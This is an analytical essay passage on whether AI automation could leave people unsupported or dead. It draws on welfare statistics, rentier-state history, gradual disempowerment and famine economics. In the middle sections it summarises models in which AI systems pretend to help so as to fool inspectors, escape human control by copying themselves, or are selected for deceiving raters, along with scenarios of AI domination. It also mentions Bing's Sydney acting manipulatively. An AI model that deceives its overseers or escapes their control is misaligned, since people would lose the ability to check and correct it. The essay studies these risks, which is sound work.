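If people receive the rent, machines make it possible to support almost three times as many people as before. A day's work then pays for only a tenth of a day's upkeep, so people live mostly on rent. If the rent goes to machines, nobody can live on the 5% that work pays. This can happen even if machines don't legally own anything. A company that spent all its rent on more machines, and none on dividends or taxes, would have the same effect.

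Korinek found that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep all the property, and machines receive only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into people's necessities.
- Machines need something that only human labour can provide.

Machines will probably use energy and land, so the second condition looks unlikely to hold on Earth. If AGI can do everything people can, the third fails by definition. The remaining condition is property. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) argues that companies would not have to keep people alive as customers, because an economy could consist of machines producing only for other machines. He suggests giving people a regular subsistence income, reserving some property for them alone,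 or steering technology toward helping them.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages fall below subsistence, because people also have income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation. Investment income depends on the rate of return, which varies widely in Korinek and Suh's model. With its parameter values, capital earns about 40% a year after depreciation in the AGI scenarios, so savings of $50,000 would yield $20,000 a year. Once a fixed resource such as minerals holds back growth, the return eventually falls to about 4%, and the same income would require $500,000.

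Many people have no savings on either scale. Barnett expects them to live on public support and charity, and warns that even people with property could lose it through expropriation or violent revolution. Shares and title deeds are claims that somebody has to enforce, and people without wages would depend on whoever enforced them.

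## Whether societies support only useful people

People with neither wages nor property live on what others provide. Rich countries support millions of people who will never work again, which counts against Premise 3, the claim that organisations will provide such support only while they gain from it. In 2019 the average member country of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich states, spent 7.7% of national output on public pensions, according to the OECD's *Social Expenditure (SOCX) Update 2023* (2023). Sickness and disability payments made up another 1.6%, and services for elderly and disabled people just under 1%.

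Some social spending pays for itself. A child who gets enough to eat will probably grow up to pay taxes, and a bricklayer whose broken leg heals goes back to laying bricks. But a government earns nothing by caring for an 85-year-old with dementia, or for a man too disabled ever to work.

Kaczynski answered that compassion and self-interest would keep the useful majority from tolerating cruelty to people who are not useful. He added that modern societies use propaganda to encourage compassion because compassion is useful to them. While most people are useful, this theory predicts the same pensions as the theory that people care about one another. The theories differ on what happens once machines have taken over the work, and Kaczynski believed that the change had already begun.

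### Kaczynski's evidence

Kaczynski claimed that technology had made more people superfluous than ever, and that governments in Europe and the United States were treating them more harshly as a result. He relied mostly on press reports from 2011 to 2017 about cuts to pensions and benefits in places such as Rhode Island, Greece, Spain and Sweden, along with a friend's letter about the cost of nursing homes. To show that American poverty was growing, he cited a median wage of $26,364 in 2010, the lowest since 1999 after adjusting for inflation, and a fall of almost 40% in the average family's net worth between 2007 and 2010.

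Both figures come from the years around the 2008 financial crisis. Kaczynski attributed the later rise in household incomes to the economic cycle but did not consider that the cycle might also explain the fall. Greece and Spain cut benefits during a debt crisis, and machines had not made their workers superfluous.

Social spending across the OECD as a whole has not declined as he expected. The table combines the 2023 update with later figures from the OECD's *Social spending*.

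| Year | Public social spending as a share of output, OECD average |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 7.9% (17 countries) |
| 2000 | 17.9% (the same 17) |
| 2007 | 17.7% |
| 2009 | 20.6% |
| 2011–2019 | about 20% |
| 2020 | 23% |
| 2021 | 22.1% |
| 2022 | 20.5% (estimate) |

Social spending as a share of output hardly changed in the years from which Kaczynski took his press reports, and in 2022 it was still higher than before the financial crisis. The pandemic tested his theory more severely because millions of people suddenly could not work. In 2020, governments in 31 OECD countries raised real social spending by 11% while output fell by 4%. Spain and the United States, where Kaczynski had seen cuts, recorded two of the three largest increases in the share. But governments expected most of the people who lost work to return to it, and those people could still vote, so his theory can also explain the increase.

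Total spending can also hold steady while each recipient gets a smaller share. If a country spends 8% of its output on pensions and 20 in every 100 people are pensioners, each pensioner gets 40% of average output per person. If the number of pensioners rises to 25 in every 100, the same 8% gives each of them only 32%. The OECD average therefore does not show that every pensioner was as well off as before.

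World figures don't support Kaczynski's trend either. Hunger increased sharply between 2019 and 2021 and has declined slightly each year since, according to Devex's *The number of hungry people worldwide is falling, says UN report*. UN News (2026) reports that it affected 8.6% of the world's people in 2022 and 7.8%, or about 645 million, in 2025. Africa now has more hungry people than any other continent. Extreme poverty, as the World Bank counts it, also became rarer after 2011, largely because Asian economies grew. These figures are little evidence for or against premise 3, because many hungry people are farmers or live in war zones and have not lost their jobs to machines.

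All these numbers come from a period when employers still needed most people. They are evidence against the early signs Kaczynski thought he had found, but they cannot show what governments would do if nobody were useful.

We can also test premise 3 by checking whether generous countries have lost out to stingy ones. The economic historian Peter Lindert studied social spending since the eighteenth century in *Growing Public* (2004). According to the description of the book in Our World in Data's *Public social expenditure as a share of GDP* (2025), he found that the net cost of this spending to a country was virtually zero and that "no Darwinian mechanism has punished the welfare states". This is evidence against Kaczynski's expectation that competition between states would wear such spending away. But if Lindert's result is partly due to healthy, secure people working better, that benefit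 would disappear when they lost their jobs.

### Taxpayers, workers and soldiers

Premise 3 also has a political version. Rulers need people to pay taxes, work and fight, and people can refuse, so rulers offer them schools, pensions and votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance on citizens was a key reason states became more responsive to them. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in schools because they needed educated workers, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

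Military technology can change how many people a ruler needs. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, takes an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a study by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron made it possible to arm many foot soldiers. Power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

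Britain gave the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918, at the end of a war that had needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers. The timing fits the theory but does not prove it, since campaigners had demanded the vote for decades. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without such a war.

Being useful is not enough to win rights. Slaves were very useful to their owners. In several Gulf states today, foreigners do most of the work and have few rights, while the state supports its citizens generously whether they work or not. People gain rights when they can withhold something rulers need or threaten to do something rulers fear. A strike is powerful only if the strikers are hard to replace and the government can't force them back to work.

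### Oil states

A government with oil can do without most of its people's work. It can hire a few thousand workers to pump the oil, then live on the money from selling it abroad. Political scientists call countries with such governments rentier states. Many researchers think oil and minerals tend to leave ordinary people poorer and less free, an effect they call the resource curse.

Drago and Laine's first example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 73.5% of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals. This is weak evidence, because untapped minerals bring in no income, and the World Bank traces the country's crisis to war, instability and authoritarian rule. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, make a better comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar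 resource income, and one autocrat ruled each of them for decades from the 1970s.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | about $8,000 | about $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

Of two rulers who did not depend on their people's taxes, Oman's built a welfare state and the other kept the state's money for his own circle. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, is therefore wrong to list Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

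Eibl and Hertog think that rulers who do not need their people will usually neglect them unless they fear a revolt. They find that this fear explains the welfare states of most Gulf monarchies, particularly Oman's, which included clinics. Drago and Laine doubt that people could rely on rulers' fear of revolt in future. A ruler who has bought off a revolt can go back to repression later, and a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones might have no revolts to fear.

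Child deaths fell by more than half even in Equatorial Guinea. The government there has certainly cost lives through neglect, but it has not tried to get rid of people it does not need.

Norway also has a lot of oil, and a state fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In a 2019 study cited by Drago and Laine, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden makes a similar point about Norway, which had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had capable, honest officials before it found oil. Norwegians could therefore decide together what to do with the money.

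Even so, Norway has always needed its people. Only about 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians pay most of the rest, and they staff the army, the hospitals and the oil platforms. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large income that nobody had to work for, but not that they can survive when nobody's work is needed.

### The intelligence curse

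Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect as oil, only stronger, and they call this effect the intelligence curse. They argue that once AI can do people's work, governments will get their revenue from AI companies and the companies that use AI. Schools and clinics will no longer pay for themselves through a more productive workforce, so governments will have less reason to fund them.

They expect it to be stronger because an oil state still needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, while AI and robots could eventually replace them all. Unlike AI, oil also runs out, which gives rulers such as those of Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them.

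A common objection is that people will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree that parents might, but ask who would pay. If parents have no wages, the money has to come from the state, which no longer profits from educated workers. Drago and Laine also argue that a state that taxed AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind competitors that did not.

Drago and Laine's theory has the advantage that people can check it as events unfold. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They suggest that if the breakdown of revenue starts to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, the curse is taking hold. Norway makes this measure less useful, though, because a high corporate tax share there hasn't harmed ordinary people.

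The theory also has trouble explaining the present, because governments that funded only what brings in revenue would not spend 7.7% of output on pensions. Drago and Laine write that the powerful also look after ordinary people because those people can vote them out or rebel. This easily explains pensions, since pensioners vote. The intelligence curse therefore requires people to lose their political power as well as their economic value.

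### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how people could lose that power without a coup or a machine uprising. They argue that people influence large institutions in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence because institutions depend on human work and thought. A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd, for example, needs soldiers willing to do it, and they may refuse if their brothers are in the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, though people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

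They apply this to the economy, culture and the state. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output and about 60% of output goes to labour, so companies mostly hire people to make things for people. If wages fell below what people need to live on and no other income replaced them, companies would make less of what people want and more of what other companies' machines need.

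Ideas have so far needed human minds to survive, which limits how harmful a popular idea can be. A sect that forbade its members to eat, for example, would not last long. If AI systems produced, recommended and responded to most of what circulates, an idea could spread without that limit. A small example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing ended up in the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney has done little harm, but it spread partly because models can reproduce it easily.

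The state would need people less as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out the laws. Protest would also have less effect if the state could predict it and did not need the protesters to return to work.

One institution could be used to correct another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem to the state. Voters would depend on the government for income and lose the leverage they had when they funded it. AI companies could also spend part of their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

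Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less influence over what happens. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines have outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think the first could lead to the second and eventually to extinction. They make a good case that people could lose influence this way. Whether mass death would follow depends on how scarce land and energy become, which they do not estimate.

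*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their power. A society where most people were losing their incomes might well have strikes, sabotage and bank failures, any of which could delay the building of data centres. But if people lost power slowly and everyone had a decent income, they might not resist.

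### Whether support could outlast usefulness

Institutions often survive the conditions that produced them. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed to draft. But both countries still needed them as workers and taxpayers, so only part of the original reason for letting them vote had gone. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and governments are slow to change, but think incentives outweigh this in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and that values changed again with industry. Those changes took generations or longer. If a right could last a century after it stopped being useful to the state, people would have that long to reinforce it. They might have much less time if their government faced rivals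 that adopted AI quickly.

People can also use their power while they still have it. In an OECD survey, 72% of respondents wanted their government to do more for their economic and social security, and only 5% wanted it to do less. A majority of that size could win elections on the issue today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after the arrival of AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to improve very rapidly. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Such early measures are worthwhile only if later governments uphold them, so voters would have to secure a lasting way to enforce them as well as the money.

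Even if compassion evolved because it helped hunter-gatherer bands, as Kaczynski's account has it, someone who nurses her dying father does so because she wants him to be comfortable. She would still want that if neither of them were useful to an employer. Many people also look after a brother with a severe disability, or give money to strangers they will never meet. People can therefore remain compassionate after compassion has stopped being useful, as long as they have something to give.

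This exposes a gap in premise 3. Kaczynski infers from all people being useless that no organisation will gain by looking after them. But if people still control the organisations, the organisations do not have to gain anything. A family that owns a farm run entirely by robots can feed its grandmother from it, though nobody in the family works there. For the family to go hungry, somebody or something would first have to take control of the farm from them. Losing their usefulness makes people's control easier to take away, because they can no longer strike, but does not itself remove it.

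### Support without power

Societies can support people who have no power. Omanis could not vote out their sultan, yet child mortality fell sharply. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy run by AI to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison illustrates powerlessness well, but cattle are useful to farmers, who feed them to sell their milk and meat. People who were neither powerful nor useful would have to rely on their rulers' goodwill.

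*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By this standard, a country that lets AI systems run its ministries has not permanently lost power if its parliament can still switch to other systems and somebody still knows how to run a ministry. If both safeguards disappear, parliament might keep its formal authority but be unable to change anything. Citizens could still receive generous pensions, but they would have no remedy if the payments stopped.

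Rulers who intended to pay for everyone's upkeep might be unable to afford it in competition with rulers who paid nothing. The size of this handicap depends on how the cost of upkeep changes relative to output. Suppose that keeping everyone in comfort would take half of a country's output today. If output grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, and the cost stayed the same, upkeep would take less than 2% of output after 20 years and less than 0.1% after 40. A rival that let its people starve would then gain almost no advantage. But if people and machines needed the same land and energy, and the prices of these rose as fast as output, upkeep would still take half of output, and a country that paid for it would be at a severe disadvantage.

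## A model of AI and human populations that depend on each other

AI systems still need people to build their chips, repair the power lines and restart the servers. Rulers who needed their subjects often had to treat them better, and in 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would be kind to people for a similar reason. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a formal model to find out when natural selection would lead to such kindness.

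Even when AI systems depend on people, helping people gives a system an advantage only if people favor the systems that help them. Suppose they do not, and one system spends part of its earnings on preventing epidemics. The technicians who maintain it stay healthy, but they also maintain its rivals, which spent nothing. The helpful system has paid for a benefit that every system shares, so it falls behind.

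### Helping people as insurance

The model groups AI systems into lineages that share software and hardware. Each training cycle lasts between three months and a year. In each cycle, a system either helps people, which uses a fraction *c* of its resources, or puts all its resources into copying itself. Lo and Zhao call systems that help "aligned" and the others "self-directed", terms that describe only the systems' behavior, not their goals. A lineage's aligned share is the fraction of its systems that help, and each new generation inherits it.

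Each cycle has a probability *p* of a shock, such as a fault in the shared software, that disables every system in a lineage at once. People then restore an aligned system with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they reward help. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its systems without people.

Helping therefore works like insurance. Suppose a shock comes once in 50 cycles, helping uses 5% of a system's resources, people choose correctly 99% of the time, and no lineage can restore itself. The table shows three lineages over 49 ordinary cycles and one shock. The first and last columns of results compare each lineage's size with what it would have been if it had never helped anyone or suffered a shock.

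| Aligned share | Size before the shock | Systems that survive the shock | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 39% | 38% | 39% | 15% |
| All | 8% | 99% | 8% |

The self-directed lineage grows fastest until the shock destroys nearly all of it. The fully aligned lineage survives almost intact, but it is small because it has devoted so much to helping. The mixed lineage ends up about 15 times as large as the self-directed lineage and nearly twice as large as the fully aligned one.

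If people restore systems but give them no other reward, the share that grows fastest in the long run is

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hₐ*/*hₕ*)/*r*,

where *r* = 2*s* − 1, *hₐ* is the lineage's own capacity to restore a system after a shock, and *hₕ* is people's capacity to do so. If the result is below 0, no systems help, and if it is above 1, they all do. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are common and helping is cheap. The second term subtracts for self-directed systems that people restore by mistake, and the third for systems that can recover without people.

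With the numbers above, the first term is 0.40 and the second is 0.01, so the aligned share is 0.39 when AI cannot restore itself. If the lineage's own capacity is a fifth of people's, the share falls to 0.19, and if it is about 0.39 of people's or more, the share is zero. AI systems can therefore stop helping people long before they can manage entirely without them. If people chose correctly only 90% of the time, the share would be 0.28 even if AI could not restore itself, and below about 78% accuracy it would be zero.

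People could also reward aligned systems in ordinary cycles, for example with money or computing power. Once the reward makes up for what a system loses by helping, selection favours full alignment, even in lineages that can restore themselves. In this example, a reward worth just over 5% of a system's normal output would be enough. But people have to be able to afford it. If AI systems together earned 20 times as much as people, paying them all a 5% reward would take everything people earned.

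### How much help people need

The share that is best for an AI lineage may be too small for people. In the model, the human population's growth rate per generation is

*γ* + Λ(*fβ₊* − (1 − *f*)*β₋*),

where *γ* is the growth rate without AI, *f* is the aligned share, *β₊* is the benefit from aligned activity and *β₋* is the harm from self-directed activity. Λ is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI systems per person.

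Suppose benefit and harm are equal, at 1 each. With an aligned share of 0.39, each unit of exposure to AI adds 0.39 to human growth and subtracts 0.61, a net loss of 0.22. If the population would otherwise grow at a rate of 0.10 per generation, it still grows until exposure reaches about 0.45. If exposure rises to 1 and stays there, the population shrinks by about 11% a generation, and eight billion people become 2.4 billion after ten generations. To prevent a decline at that exposure, the aligned share would have to be at least 0.45.

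The result depends heavily on the ratio of benefit to harm. If an aligned system did three times as much good as a self-directed one did harm, a 0.25 share of aligned systems would be enough at any exposure, and a 0.39 share would make the human population larger than it would have been without AI.

### Why AI that needs people cannot wipe them out

As long as AI lineages cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population also hurts AI, because each shock destroys more AI systems when there are fewer people to restore them. People are then less exposed to AI, and their numbers can grow again. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions the human population cannot fall to zero. In one of their simulations, the human population declines, AI collapses, the human population recovers, and AI starts to grow again.

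The proof assumes that the human population can still grow without AI and that the harm AI does has an upper limit. It also allows the population to fall very low. In the model, a population can recover from any number above zero, but a few hundred real survivors scattered across several continents might not.

AI can escape this limit without being fully independent. Suppose a lineage grows by 10% in an ordinary cycle and can restore only a fifth of its systems after a shock. After 49 ordinary cycles and one shock, it is still 21 times its starting size, without any help from people. If such a lineage outgrows people and its aligned share stays too low, the human population falls toward zero. As the human population shrinks, it can restore fewer systems, so selection favours AI that helps people even less.

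The same feedback can also save people. A growing human population can restore more systems, which makes helping more valuable. In another of Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI could restore itself to some extent and the aligned share started too low. People's survival depended on the share rising far enough before AI became too abundant. This happened within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs, which differed only in when shocks happened. In one run where people survived, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI's growth and gave them time, compared with only one shock in a run where they did not.

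### Why people might stop rewarding help

One way AI lineages could come to need people less is by maintaining their own backups. In the example, a system that spends 5% of its resources on helping people is almost fully restored after a shock. If spending the same 5% on spare hardware gave it more protection, selection would favour lineages that switched to hardware and stopped helping people altogether. The change would be abrupt, because a lineage gains nothing by putting resources into the less effective protection.

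The other way is to become too numerous for people to look after. Suppose people can restore a fixed total number of systems, and a lineage's own capacity starts at 4% of what people can do for each system. The aligned share is then 35%. If the number of systems grows tenfold, people can do only a tenth as much for each. The lineage's own capacity is now 40% of what people can do for each system, and the aligned share drops to zero, although neither technology nor human behaviour has changed.

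People may also stop checking which systems deserve help. Suppose a hospital investigates which AI systems have behaved well before it pays to restore any. The hospital pays for the investigation, but its neighbours benefit just as much from the systems' better behaviour. Lo and Zhao find that if everyone shares the benefit equally, selection among people eliminates those who check. With the numbers used here, if everyone else restored systems at random, at least 56% of people would have to check with 99% accuracy for any systems to help. If those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

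This part of the model is less convincing. It treats checking as an inherited trait that spreads because people who have it leave more descendants. In practice, a government can hire inspectors within a year and make everyone pay for them through taxes.

### Penalties and their limits

People can also restrict AI systems directly, by refusing to run or copy those that behave badly. In Lo and Zhao's model of such control, inspectors penalise systems that they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge one system in ten. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%. Pretending to help reduces it by 15% and always fools the inspectors, while copying itself out of their reach reduces it by 20%. The table shows growth per cycle relative to that of a self-directed system that nobody penalises.

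| Penalty | Self-directed | Helps | Pretends to help | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Only penalties between about 12% and 56% favour systems that help. Self-directed systems do best below that range, and systems that pretend to help do best above it, because inspectors sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake and never catch the pretenders. If pretending took fewer resources than helping, no penalty would favour helping. More accurate inspections widen the range, and with perfect inspections even the harshest penalty would favour helping, as long as pretending and escaping still took more resources.

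Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In his model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each system gets. Systems don't necessarily improve, because they can design worse successors. But if performance has an upper limit and each design has some chance of leaving exact copies that only copy themselves, the population approaches the best performance it can reach. If people reward both real ability and the ability to deceive them, the population ends up with as much of both as possible.

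Harris suggests replacing human judgment with automatic tests. This would stop selecting for systems that deceive people, though systems might still exploit flaws in the tests. He assumes that deception and ability add to a system's score independently. If people caught some deceivers and cut off their computing power, deception would be less rewarding. His model doesn't include a human population, so it can show what kind of AI people would breed but not whether people would survive.

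Lo and Zhao also consider what happens if human control ends and people restore all systems at random. If helping takes 5% of resources and there are 50 training cycles per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones falls to about a thirteenth of its former value within a generation. The change is much slower if people keep favouring aligned systems. In simulations of this case, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended, but fell to between 20% and 48% in the long run.

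To keep control of AI, people must also be able to manage without it. Lo and Zhao assume that this ability reduces people's growth somewhat in normal times but protects them when AI fails. In one example, with 50 training cycles per human generation, everyone keeps the ability if AI fails once in 100 cycles. If it fails once in 500, only about a third do, and people can no longer impose penalties large enough to make helping worthwhile. More reliable AI thus weakens people's control over it. However, the model assumes that only people who can do without AI have children when it fails, which is far harsher than the effect of most power cuts.

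Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, also finds that both too little and too much control can lead to bad outcomes. His simulation tracks human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Of the 1,225 starting points in his grid, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a state with little benefit. Domination was most common when AI started out highly developed. These percentages describe the grid he chose and are not probabilities. His measure of coexistence also includes AI development, so strict control scores badly partly by definition, even though it prevented domination. His model leaves out selection among AI lineages, which is the competition that is supposed to endanger people.

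### Testing the assumptions

Nobody knows how often shocks will hit whole AI lineages or how much of a burden helping will be. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. The aligned share was high enough for people in 2.4% of the combinations, even with the assumption that AI could not restore itself. That figure was 99.7% when they assumed more frequent shocks, less burdensome help, more accurate people and a lower required share all at once. It was 36.4% with the original ranges and a reward worth 20% of normal output. They warn against reading any of these figures as the chance that people will survive.

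The length of a training cycle also affects the result. If each cycle took half as long while shocks came as often as before, the chance of a shock in each cycle would halve. If helping still used 5% of resources per cycle, the aligned share in the first example would fall from 0.39 to 0.19.

In the basic model, each system in a lineage decides independently whether to help people. But copies of the same software may all behave alike. With the numbers used here, all of them help if the lineage's capacity to restore its own systems is below about 8% of people's capacity to restore them, and none help if it is higher. People would therefore be safer than in the basic model while AI depended on them almost completely, but they would lose all help much sooner.

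Most of the results also assume that lineages adjust immediately. In the simulations of what happens after control ends, lineages typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to their long-run share. Even 12 generations is about three centuries, long enough for people to change their laws many times.

The assumption about shared benefits fits some services better than others. Preventing an epidemic helps everyone, but an accounting program mainly helps the company that pays for it. The model would count that payment as a reward, which the formula for the aligned share leaves out. In the model, a self-directed system earns its full income without providing any costly help, whereas most companies today earn theirs by selling something people want. The formula is therefore too pessimistic about systems that have to please human customers, but only while those customers have money.

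The model's most important assumption is that self-directed AI harms people. If *β₋* were zero, people would keep growing even if no system ever helped them. Because the model assumes this harm, it cannot show that competition with AI would kill people. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they did not derive the harm from an economic model of production and resources. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, comes closer to doing so. People and machines in his model share the economy's output, so machines harm people if they take more of it than they add.

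The equation for human growth also doesn't specify how the population would shrink. A population could fall by 11% a generation because of repeated famines, or because women have about 1.9 children each, which is more than in most rich countries today.

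## How many people could die, and by what means

Kaczynski's premise 4 is that organisations eliminate the people they no longer maintain, but he does not say how those people would die. Necessities could become too expensive, or industry could make the Earth uninhabitable. A ruling group or AI systems could kill people. People could also have too few children to replace themselves. Only some of these require somebody to want the deaths, and others could happen without anyone noticing them.

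### Necessities priced out of reach

Moravec expected robot companies to outbid people for land. Machines already compete with people for crops on a small scale. The United States turns more than a third of its maize into ethanol, most of which fuels cars. Hardly any Americans starve as a result, because they can afford other food.

People have starved near food they could not afford. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen studied the Bengal famine of 1943, which by his estimate killed about three million people. He calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had made the price of rice rise much faster than rural wages. A farm labourer's daily pay no longer bought enough rice for his family. Fishermen and barbers went hungry too,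 because their customers were spending everything on food.

Sharecroppers, who received part of the crop instead of money, fared better than labourers. So did many workers in Calcutta, who could buy subsidised rice and worked in a city whose factories and docks mattered to the war. The government therefore fed the people most useful to it, as premise 3 predicts. But the labourers were useful too, since landowners needed them for the next harvest, and they starved anyway because nobody paid them enough in time.

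Some historians think Bengal's harvest was much worse than Sen believed. The Bangladesh famine of 1974 is a clearer example, because Bangladesh had more food per person that year than in the years just before and after. Floods had left labourers without work, and fear of a shortage had driven up prices.

In Bengal, the army began distributing food in late 1943 and a large harvest in December brought prices down, though disease kept killing people for months. Independent India has mostly prevented such famines by giving people money. During a severe drought in Maharashtra in 1972–73, the state hired millions of people to build roads and dig wells. Their wages let them buy food, which traders brought in from elsewhere. The state would have hired them even if nobody had needed the roads. Sen credits this record to elections and a free press, which put political pressure on governments to prevent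 famine.

In an AI economy, a government could support people without jobs in the same way, as long as there was food for them to buy. If machines had taken over half the world's farmland, handing out money would only raise prices further. The government would then have to ration food or reserve land for growing it.

The Bengal famine killed about 5% of the province's people within roughly a year, and then food prices fell. If machines were outbidding people for land, food prices might never fall. The first to die would be people with no land or savings whose governments had no AI companies to tax. A government that owned shares in those companies could feed its citizens for as long as it chose. A poor country that imports grain and pays for it with cheap labour could lose its income and its food at the same time. Deaths could reach hundreds of millions or more, depending on whether rich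 countries supported people abroad.

### Heat from industry on Earth

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A large enough industry could therefore overheat the Earth even if it emitted no greenhouse gases.

The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives similar values, which work out to about 121,000 and 20 terawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts.

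If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or 1,220 terawatts, after ln(61)/ln(1.3) ≈ 16 years. That is about 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre and the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions at 2.7.

A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction *q* of the absorbed sunlight, Balbi and Lingam's model gives a warming of

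Δ*T* = *T*₀[(1 + *q*)^¼ − 1],

where *T*₀ is the Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin. With *q* at 1%, the warming is about 0.7°C. This is probably too low, because the model leaves out feedbacks such as warmer air holding more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Human activities had already warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), with an effect per square metre only slightly larger than 2.4 watts.

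Most people would survive the first 16 years of such growth. The table applies the same formula to the danger thresholds that Balbi and Lingam use, and compares 30% growth with the 1.7% growth in energy supply in 2025.

| Warming | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 30% growth | Years at 1.7% growth | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 16 | 240 | About half of today's warming again |
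| 6°C | 9% | 24 | 370 | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 12°C | 18% | 27 | 410 | Large regions too hot for people |
| 42°C | 72% | 32 | 500 | The Earth starts losing its water to space |

At 30% growth, warming would go from mild to making large regions unlivable in about 11 years, though the oceans would delay this somewhat. People in hot, humid countries who could not afford cooling would die first, and failing harvests would kill many others. If growth continued, everyone on Earth would eventually die, however useful they were.

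Worldwide energy use has never grown by 30% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith report that AI's electricity demand has grown by about 15% a year over the past five years, but AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. For all energy use to grow by 30% a year, robots would probably have to build power stations and factories with little human help.

The amount of added heat also depends on the energy source. Fossil fuels and nuclear power add new heat, while solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, consider solar power safe. But Balbi and Lingam point out that dark panels also absorb light the Earth would otherwise reflect. In their model, perfectly efficient black panels add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. Panels that convert a quarter of the light need four times the area, so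 they would add about 1.2 units.

Supplying 1,220 terawatts would take roughly 26 million square kilometres of such panels, more than one and a half times the area of the world's cropland. Unless the owners built only in deserts and on oceans, solar farms would replace the cropland that feeds many people before the heat became dangerous.

### Moving industry off the planet

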